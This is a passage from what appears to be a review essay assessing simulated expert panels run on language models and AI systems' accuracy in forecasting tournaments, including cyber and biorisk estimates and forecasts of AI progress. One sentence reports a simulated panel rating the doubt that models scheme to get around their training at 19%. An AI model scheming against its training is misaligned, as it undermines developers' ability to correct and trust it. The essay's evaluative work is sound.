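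The result is real, but the choice of comparison makes the models look better. GPT-5.1's forecasts were within 5.0 points of the higher panel's, and the two panels were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must differ from the lower panel by at least 11.6 points on average. Opus 4.1 was above the higher panel, so its gap from the lower one is probably nearer 30 points. Each panel had only a few people, so different panelists could have made either model look much better or worse.

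The format also made some agreement likely. Everyone started from 25% and saw the tasks in order of difficulty, so it is unsurprising that both people's and models' estimates rose from one task to the next. The models differed most from the humans on the middle task, where the models estimated 51–61% and the humans 30–39%. The human experts had remarked that this task was easier than its listed solving time suggested. Lorenz and Fritz think this may explain the gap. If so, the models more or less accepted the listed time and the experts didn't.

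### The ransomware estimates

Murray, Quarks and colleagues had their nine experts make estimates in two rounds, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. They also ran a simulated panel on the same scenario, using five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated panel had only one round, because a second had made little difference to quality in early trials.

On probabilities, such as the chance that one stage of an attack succeeds, the simulated panel was within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. But a probability cannot exceed 1, and both panels started from the same baseline values, so their estimates had little room to differ. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that models can replace experts than people often suggest.

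The agreement broke down for quantities, which, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. The simulated panel's estimates of the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. Total risk is the product of all these factors, so the gaps multiply. If three quantities are each 54% too low, their product is about a tenth of what it should be. The experts estimated far larger increases in total risk than the simulated panel, in places more than ten times as large. Murray, Quarks and colleagues conclude that their simulated estimates of total risk may all be too low.

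The simulated panellists also differed less from one another than the human experts did, and gave narrower uncertainty ranges, especially for the most capable AI. The researchers say this could reflect real agreement or a lack of variety among the personas. It isn't possible to tell which from the data.

Oddly, the simulated panel's risk estimates did not rise steadily with AI capability. At each level, the prompt stated that the AI could solve the current task and every easier one, so the estimates should never have fallen from one level to the next, but for some factors they did. The researchers offer three explanations. The model may have responded to how relevant each task was to the attack rather than how hard it was. It may have judged the tasks' difficulty more accurately than the researchers did. Or the humans, who saw all the tasks at once, may have adjusted their answers to rise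 steadily. Lorenz and Fritz let each panellist see its earlier answers, which may be why their panels' estimates rose more steadily.

The human experts' estimates also had flaws. One expert estimated a quantity at a third of its value without AI, and another gave the same number for every level of capability.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper on the method, lists four checks on the simulated experts: whether their estimates track the difficulty of benchmark tasks, whether the added risk rises with difficulty, whether the estimates respond sensibly to stronger attackers or defenders, and how the trends compare with those of human groups. These are reasonable checks on consistency, but a panel could pass all of them with a total that is ten times too low.

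The researchers used simulated estimates for all nine scenarios, though they had a human panel for only one. A single cybersecurity expert read through the results to look for implausible values. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Lorenz and Fritz put the same ransomware questions to their own panels and found a similar pattern for probabilities but a quite different one for quantities. The table shows the median estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task.

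| Quantity | Value without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Opus 4.1 gave far higher estimates than the human experts, whereas Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same company, had given lower estimates than the experts on similar factors. The two teams wrote their prompts differently, so the choice of model may not fully explain the difference. Still, these results don't show that language models in general give higher or lower estimates of these risks than experts do.

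The written reasons don't explain the gap between GPT-5.1's and Opus 4.1's estimates. Both panels listed the same limits on the number of criminal groups, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but their estimates differed by more than a factor of six. Lorenz and Fritz had another model label 1,862 reasons from humans and models by the kinds of argument they contained. After accounting for the panel and the question, these labels explained less than 2% of the variation in the estimates. A reader here couldn't have worked out the numbers from the reasoning, even though having reasoning for every number is a claimed advantage of simulated panels.

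### An ambiguous question about ransoms

One of the ransomware questions asked for the average ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. A panellist could start from $550,000, or multiply that by 30% to get about $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, including those where nobody pays. The human experts all used $550,000. In both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels, four of the five personas used $165,000.

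Lorenz and Fritz treat $550,000 as the intended reading. The four personas' reading was also defensible, since the question in the risk model was about the average across all successful attacks. Without the human panel, though, readers might not have noticed the difference in interpretation. Four of the five simulated panellists, with different job titles, agreed on a figure to within a few thousand dollars, and a reader would have taken it for a solid estimate.

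Opus 4.1 did worse in the second round. The persona that had started from $550,000 estimated $575,000 in the first round. The mediator's summary then gave a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher. The persona cut its estimate to $275,000, saying it had been an outlier and "should moderate downward". In a human Delphi, rounds seem to help because the best-informed panellists mostly keep their answers and the others move towards them, but here the better-informed persona moved towards the others. The matching persona on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

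When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to make clear that it meant the amount paid by those who pay, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000. The GPT-5.1 panel then stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of capability, while Opus 4.1 again rose well above it at the highest level. The result shows why it is useful to be able to rerun a panel at little cost.

The panellists' written reasons weren't always enough to make this diagnosis, however. The GPT-5.1 panellists showed the multiplication in theirs, but the Opus 4.1 panellists mentioned only modest increases. The $165,000 appeared only in the longer reasoning that the model produces before its answer, so an organiser who kept just the published rationales would have missed it.

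### The ice-sheet study

The third human study was about sea-level rise rather than AI. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published 22 specialists' estimates of how much melting ice sheets will add to sea levels by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, under low and high warming scenarios. Lorenz and Fritz had usable answers from 14 of the specialists. For their simulated panels, they wrote new personas, such as a glacier specialist and a researcher who reconstructs past climates.

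For 2050 under high warming, the human median was 120 mm, and GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both gave roughly half that, about 65 mm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's estimate was still near half the human median, but Opus 4.1's was close to the human one, and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6.

The human study came out before both models' training cutoffs, and the models may well have learned from it. If they had just repeated its estimate, their own would have been much closer to 120 mm. They may have repeated other, lower published projections, or weighed the evidence differently from the specialists. The projections can be checked in 2050 if the world roughly follows one of the two warming paths.

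Lorenz and Fritz also used this study to show that a simulated panel can take in new evidence. They added measurements from after 2018 to the briefing and re-ran GPT-5.1, and its medians fell by between 11% and 28%. For 2300 under high warming, the estimate fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. The new measurements showed that each ice sheet had stayed within about 0.2 mm of its earlier trend for a few years, with margins of error larger than that. A cut of 237 mm seems large for this evidence. Lorenz and Fritz claim only that the panel can respond, and their sensitivity test requires estimates to move in the appropriate direction but doesn't assess the size of the change.

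### Personas and base models

As calculated in the previous section, ten copies of one model can make a panel less accurate, and personas help only if they make the copies' errors differ. Lorenz and Fritz measured differences in the personas' answers rather than in their errors, but this is the nearest available evidence.

On the ransomware questions, two personas on the same base model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, and the same persona on two different base models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between base models fell only to 4.4 and was then about nine times the difference between personas.

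Lorenz and Fritz also tried the malware questions with the five simulated security specialists replaced by five panellists who shared one superforecaster persona. The panel's average moved by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, much less than the 16.6-point gap between the two groups of people, so the specialist job titles seem to add little.

Human experts also moved towards each other after feedback, but less. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure of the spread in panellists' estimates, the human panel went from 0.73 to 0.55 and the Opus 4.1 panel from 0.49 to 0.19. The GPT-5.1 panel started at 0.10, so it had little further to fall. Lorenz and Fritz advise organisers to judge uncertainty from the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models rather than the final spread.

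For an organiser, the choice of base model matters much more than the choice between five and fifty personas. The panel estimated 27 criminal groups when run on GPT-5.1 and 175 when run on Opus 4.1. An organiser who used only one of these models would have seen no sign of this difference in the panel's output.

### Panels that run on one model

Several other teams ran simulated panels in 2025 on a single, older base model. They had less to compare their results with, and the weaknesses are easier to see.

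Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used a simulated panel to estimate probabilities for the doubts that critics might raise about a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to release. The panel consisted of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap 2024 model, which shared 40 roles such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. It answered in up to five rounds and stopped early once the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 points. The final average gave more weight to panellists who changed their answers least between rounds.

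The simulated panel was first tested on 100 Metaculus questions that had been posted after the model's training cutoff and had since resolved. Surprisingly, it was better calibrated than the Metaculus community, which could sometimes draw on more than six months of later news. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time, so one that gives 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated when 30% of the events happen, even though its forecasts don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the community's.

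The panel then rated eight doubts about a safety case on cyber misuse. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including claims as different as that companies have little incentive to shut a system down and that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. The eighth, that models scheme to get around their training, got 19%. Barrett and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times, and the results varied by only 4 to 7 points, which they count as a strength. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but such similar ratings for seven unrelated claims look more like a model's habitual way of expressing "fairly likely" than seven separate judgements.

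The answers are also much less precise than the method requires. Barrett and colleagues calculate that reaching 95% confidence in a small argument with seven parts takes 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A panel whose answers vary by 4 to 7 points from run to run cannot distinguish 99.3% from 95%.

*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini for every role, including the organiser. Each of 12 runs had five rounds and 5 or 15 panellists with randomly chosen nationalities and careers. Geopolitical tension and collaboration came up in all 12 runs, and economic inequality between countries came up in 11. One of these two themes came first in every run. Most of the views were positive, and many of the problems raised amounted to AI not spreading fast enough.

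No run mentioned existential risk or the possibility of conscious AI. The study attributes this partly to the constructive tone of its opening questions and does not settle how much was due to the model. An organiser who relied on such a panel to list the issues, as panellists do in the first round of a classical Delphi, would have missed existential risk, which many specialists take seriously.

According to the study, simulated panels are also largely free of the bandwagon effect, in which people move towards the majority view, because no panellist has a stronger personality than the others. The Opus 4.1 persona that abandoned its $575,000 estimate for being an outlier is a clear counterexample.

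In *AI-Delphi*, Nóbrega, Martinez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo imitate 18 public figures, including the economist Thomas Piketty and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, and answer a questionnaire on the future of work as each of them. ChatGPT suggested whom to imitate, and the questionnaire came from a human Delphi study by the Millennium Project, a futures research network. The simulated panel expected global unemployment to rise from around 12% in 2030 to 22% in 2050, while the human panel had expected 16% and 24%.

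Nóbrega and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of forecasts. But the studies share only three forecast dates, 2030, 2040 and 2050, and any two lines that rise steadily through three points will be almost perfectly correlated. The two panels' ratings of ways to create work and income are more informative. The simulated panel ranked the options in a similar order to the human panel, with a rank correlation of about 0.75, but was more optimistic, rating their likelihood at an average of 3.60 on a five-point scale against the humans' 2.79. The human panel also expressed more scepticism, including about political inertia and the risk of collapse.

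In a further experiment, on higher education in Brazil, 15 simulated experts rated how likely three scenarios were. All 15 rated two of the scenarios "Probable" in both rounds. One of the people imitated, Nelson Maculan Filho, read the answers given in his name and agreed with about 85% of them. His agreement may not show that the simulation captured his particular views, because nobody asked him to rate the answers of the other 14 personas. Since all of them gave the same ratings on two of the scenarios, he might have agreed with many of their answers too. Agreeing with a sensible statement is also easier than arriving at it unprompted.

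### What agreement with experts can show

A simulated panel might closely match a human panel because both draw the right conclusions from the relevant facts, or because the model repeats what people in the field, including the experts, usually say. Nóbrega and colleagues concede that they would expect some agreement between their panel and the published literature, because the model learned from that literature.

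Lorenz and Fritz tested models on the two cybersecurity studies, which were published after the training cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the results. But the experts had already been expressing their opinions in reports, papers and blog posts for years. A model trained on those could predict what the experts would say without knowing more about cybercrime than they did, and it would reproduce their mistakes.

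Changing the evidence could help separate the two explanations. Lorenz and Fritz withheld information only on the benchmarks, where they could check the answers. The same experiment would be easy to run on the expert questions. If a model gave the same chance of a successful attack with and without the briefing, the number would have come from its training. If the estimate changed, somebody would still have to judge whether it had changed by the right amount, as the ice-sheet example shows.

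Whether agreement is desirable also depends on the model's role. If a simulated panel stands in for people, the organisers want close agreement because it gives them a similar answer for a few dollars, though it also reproduces the human panel's mistakes. In a mixed panel, a model that agrees closely with the experts adds very little. If GPT-5.1 had joined five experts as a sixth member and differed from their average by 5 points, the average would have moved by less than one point. Opus 4.1's estimate of 175 criminal groups would have moved the mean a great deal, but without an outcome nobody can tell whether it would have improved the forecast.

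## How accurate language models are in forecasting tournaments

When experts and models disagreed in the malware, ransomware and ice-sheet studies, there was no way to tell who was more accurate. Forecasting tournaments can settle such disagreements because their questions are resolved within weeks or months. Two of them regularly compare AI systems with very good human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP panel, runs ForecastBench, and the platform Metaculus runs FutureEval. Humans were clearly ahead in both in 2025, but by summer 2026 the gap between the best humans and the best AI systems was too small to distinguish from chance.

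### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench sets 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates using public data such as share prices, conflict records and Wikipedia tables. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from four platforms where people bet on events or forecast them. One asked whether the United States would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. The two halves count equally towards the final score.

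Entrants on the main leaderboard may use any tools, including web search and several models at once. For market questions, the prompt also includes the platform's probability from ten days earlier (the "price" in the rest of this section).

The human benchmark dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters each answered one set of questions. An AI system that enters in 2026 gets entirely different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts every score for difficulty, which adds some error at each step. For market questions, difficulty is the Brier score of the platform's probability on the day forecasts are due, ten days after the date of the price in the prompt. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from how well other forecasters did. The estimate relies on AI models that answered several rounds to connect the old questions with the new ones.

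Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 in October 2025, while the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so superforecasters reduced that error by 68% and GPT-4.5 by 60%. The median forecast from the general public fell from second on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year. Extending the trend in a straight line, Bastani and colleagues expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026.

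By January 2026 the gap was 0.017. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes the two systems that tied for second place behind the superforecasters. xAI, an AI developer, gave a preview version of its Grok 4.20 model a search tool, had it make eight forecasts for each question and averaged them. Cassi, a forecasting company, built a longer pipeline that splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from more than one model and has another model review the reasoning.

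### Likely parity in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

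Calling a system "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters is a weaker claim than calling it equal to them. The institute's test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The result was 41% for Cassi, 15% and 16% for xAI's entries, and 14% for Google DeepMind's. A result of 14% is compatible with a real human lead that the test had too little data to confirm.

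The institute says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority, and that they may shift as more questions resolve. Its most important caveat is that the human forecasts are from 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that gets less reliable every month. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not seem to have published results by early December.

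Seventeen entries also ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and ranks a system about ten days after it enters. This result is less impressive because dataset questions favor language models, which are best at looking up a data series and working out how often it rises.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

FutureEval avoids the problem of old forecasts because Metaculus recruits human forecasters for each season that compares them with bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots, 111 of them built by outside developers, competed on 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their record and calls Pros, answered 99 of those questions. The questions covered subjects from elections to car deliveries, and all resolved within a few months.

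Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so lucky guesses on the shared questions cannot get a bot onto the team. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The Pros have three days for each question, can see one another's forecasts and can discuss them. The bots answer in the last 90 minutes and cannot see what the Pros said.

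The bot team's head-to-head score on a question is 100 × ln(b ÷ p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the Pros gave it. If the bots gave 70% to something that happened and the Pros gave it 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or about −13. A score of zero is a tie. The table shows the average scores since 2024, which Wilson updates to summer 2026, and converts each one into the typical difference in probability.

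| Season | Bot team's average score | Probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, compared with the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

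The bots did not steadily improve before 2026. Their scores in the first four seasons are uncertain enough that their true accuracy may not have changed. The jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be due to chance, but the further gain in summer could easily be.

Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Metaculus found that the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This pattern matters for a mixed panel because one would expect it if the two groups make different mistakes. Scoring the average of the two teams' forecasts would test that directly.

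### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

The spring analysis also tested bot teams of different sizes. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but the results were too noisy to show which size was best. Larger teams scored worse, with scores levelling off at around 50 bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the Pros did. The top ten bots were almost level with the Pros.

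The formulas for combining forecasts predict this pattern. An extra forecaster helps by making different mistakes, and these bots had a lot in common. Among the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey, all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Metaculus ran 65 of the bots itself, mostly using the same prompt with different models. Once a team has a few good bots, adding weaker ones with similar errors adds their inaccuracy and cancels out very little of the existing error. Taking the median limits the effect of a few extreme forecasts, but it doesn't correct the result when most of the bots are mediocre.

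By contrast, the makers of the open-source bot that placed highest include Grok in its set of models because Grok's errors are less like those of the others. Panel organisers could choose three or four AI systems in the same way.

An organiser who simply asked a chatbot for a number would not get the accuracy in the table either. Metaculus's own bots search for news, answer a fixed prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the answers. The best of them, running on GPT-5.1, placed only 18th of 173 in spring, although a bot of this kind had reached the top ten in most earlier seasons. The leading bots do far more research. Metaculus also compared eight pairs of versions of the same model, and the version that reasoned for longer scored higher in every pair. With longer reasoning, GPT-5.1's average rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points in the bots' own ranking.

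### Copying the price

A high score alone does not show that a model has information the human crowd lacks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that many benchmark questions come from platforms where people are already forecasting the answer. A model can find those forecasts with a search engine, or they may have been in its training data. If it repeats them, it scores as well as the crowd, which makes the claim that it matches human performance circular.

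Bastani and colleagues noticed in October 2025 that GPT-4.5 led all other models on ForecastBench's market questions, although newer and generally stronger models had entered. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

A model that makes the same errors as the price adds nothing to a panel that already has the price, because no weight on its forecast can improve the combined forecast. It would help a panel without the price, but the organisers could get the same improvement by looking up the price.

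Several tests can separate a copier from a forecaster with information of its own:

- Hide the price and see how much accuracy the model loses. This works only if the model cannot search for the price itself.
- Subtract the price's Brier score from the model's. Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring systems on this edge over the crowd, in which case the benchmark can show everyone the price.
- Mix the model's forecast with the price and check whether the mixture is more accurate than the price alone, as Tiwari and colleagues did with markets, crowds and statistical models.
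- Let the system trade. A forecaster that only knows the price has no reason to expect a profit.

The last test has produced the most dramatic stories. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a startup founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes him. But people whose AI lost money are much less likely to talk about it, and a trader can also make money by reacting quickly to news without judging probabilities any better than the market does.

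### Scores measured against the price

A pseudonymous author carried out the second test in August 2026, using ForecastBench's public data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) covers 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions each. It links to its code, so readers can check the method, and its analysis reproduces the superforecasters' published score of 75.6 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect record scores 100.

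Of the 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the price's.

Dominus says the 442 lost to the price they saw, but the calculation uses ForecastBench's difficulty scores, so it compares them with the platform's probability on the day forecasts were due. That probability was ten days newer than the price they saw and more accurate, which makes the 442 look somewhat worse than they were. Copying the older price would score about 70.9 on the index, and 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no higher. Cassi scored 76.6.

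It is harder to say whether Cassi's edge is real. Ninety forecasters were not clearly worse than the price. If none of them had any edge, about two would still look significantly better than the price by chance when each is tested without correcting for multiple comparisons, and two did. Dominus replies that other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters in advance, so it is fair to test these two without the correction. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for its high score on largely the same questions.

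The superforecasters' edge is also uncertain because it is based on 57 resolved questions from a single day in 2024. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.002 to 0.035, is wider than the 0.020 gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in 2025, so there could be a sizeable difference in either direction despite "parity" on market questions.

Dominus also compared the benchmark's own models, which had no search tools, with and without the price in their prompts. Without the price, their median score was 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. With it, their median score was 68.1, slightly lower than they would have scored by copying the price. Nearly all of their accuracy therefore came from the price.

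Cassi's system also uses the market price. In the version that Bastani and colleagues described in January, a model reviews any forecast that differs widely from the price and may change the forecast. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. Using the price is sensible, and the superforecasters did so too. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". But because Cassi's published forecast already partly reflects the price, an organiser who combined it with a market price would count the price twice.

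A forecaster can be less accurate than the market price and still improve a forecast that combines the two, so the recalculation does not show that the 442 forecasters add no useful information. The third test, which mixes each forecast with the price, would show which ones do, and it is the test that panel organisers should care about.

Recalculation lowered the superforecasters' index on market questions from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts were two years old and had not changed. The index depends on the average difficulty of all market questions, and newer questions were harder for the market to predict. Leaderboard scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day.

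### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism of the parity finding comes from Good Judgment, which published *Not So Fast* eight days after the institute's announcement. The company sells superforecasters' work to governments and businesses and would lose customers if AI could do the job for a few dollars.

Good Judgment's main complaint is that the human benchmark is a single snapshot from 2024 of people working mostly alone, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts. The research it cites found that teams consistently do better than individuals. The institute had already conceded that the benchmark was old. Good Judgment says that if the superforecasters worked the same way again, a new round would only make the benchmark more recent.

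FutureEval addresses much of this objection. Its Pros are current, can discuss the questions, and can read one another's forecasts, yet the bots drew almost level with them. Good Judgment had itself cited Metaculus, describing its Pros as leading "by a large margin", but that description was soon out of date. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result.

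Good Judgment also objects that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, call for sports statistics more than political judgement. Paleka and colleagues found a similar imbalance in an early set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, where half came from one database of armed conflicts and only 4% were about science and technology. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters make the same point, and one adds that if enough AI systems enter, a system will eventually beat the human score by luck.

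Good Judgment fairly criticizes the July announcement for ignoring the problem of copying. It cites a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system did only as well as the market and, according to its written reasons, relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters did better, according to Good Judgment, partly by staying at 100% before the September 2025 cut while the market was in the low 90s. But the gain on that one decision is tiny. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064 and the superforecasters' was zero.

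Good Judgment later provided better evidence that people can beat a market. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that its superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. The result did not depend on Alaska, which was still too close to call. But the superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won. Senate races tend to swing together, so the 16 results are closer to one good judgement about the national mood than to 16 separate successes. The comparison did not include an AI system.

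*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) is by a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting bots, which gives him an interest in the debate. In 2025 he wrote that the best models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He now believes people often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travel plans.

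This is the most plausible explanation of how a model could have information that a panel lacks. The information was public, but few human forecasters would have spent an evening reading it. The model's advantage should be largest where there are many obscure documents to read, and smaller where everyone has read the same few reports.

### Rare events

Even a fair tournament would mostly measure skill on questions unlike those that a panel on AI risk answers. Tournament questions resolve within months, and the average Brier score depends mainly on events that could go either way. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 50 toss-up questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores 0.125. One who gives every rare event a 5% chance but cuts the error on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about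 0.1 and wins easily, because lower scores are better.

A panel on AI catastrophe would want a forecaster who is good at predicting rare events, but a leaderboard could rank that forecaster below one who is worse at it.

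## Forecasting AI itself

The best AI systems now roughly match very good human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that skill may not carry over to questions about AI. Superforecasters have the same skill, yet they have done badly at predicting AI progress.

### Human forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to forecast long-term threats to humanity and many short-term indicators. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those outcomes. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems achieved. The first three rows are benchmarks of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

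| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes came from the same wave of progress, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large miss than to four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

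Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Expecting little change works well on most questions. In the standard prompt it published for its own bots, Metaculus tells the model to remember that good forecasters favour the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for forecasting car deliveries and stock-market listings, but anyone who followed it on AI benchmarks over the past few years would have done badly.

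LEAP's panellists, who had the XPT results to learn from, still expected too little. In late 2025, the median expert thought that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. (The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them.)

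The same thing happened within a single survey the next spring. LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest software task an AI system could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The best system stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a system reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

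Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, includes his own misses. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Todd chose which forecasts to review, and he had argued publicly since early 2025 that AI was advancing quickly.

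Forecasts of AI progress are not always too low. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters were clearly too low on only one benchmark, Cybench, the set of hacking tasks that Lorenz and Fritz used. The median forecast was 20 points short. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

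Todd also says that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. This matters for risk panels because a catastrophe is an effect in the world, not a benchmark score. Forecasters who underestimate how fast capabilities improve could still be right about harms if other factors, such as criminals' lack of skill or defenders' responses, limit those harms.

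The XPT data are little help in choosing between people who disagree about such harms. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. This may be partly because a correlation would have been hard to detect with only 38 questions and small differences in skill between the groups. Still, a high tournament score doesn't seem to be a reason to prefer a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe, and it is hard to see why this would be different for a model.

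### A capability that had already arrived

In one study, a mistake about AI capabilities directly affected an estimate of risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one at 0.3% a year, but raised it to 1.5% when asked to assume that language models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

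The researchers then checked, and found that models had already passed the virology threshold. The median respondent had expected that to happen after 2030.

The 0.3% estimate therefore rested on conditions that no longer held. Over five years, an annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 1.5%, and an annual risk of 1.5% to about 7.3%. But replacing 0.3% with 1.5% would be premature, because the virology test covered only one of the abilities the experts considered, and people often decide that a test meant less than they thought once a machine has passed it. The experts also thought that safeguards on the models, combined with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

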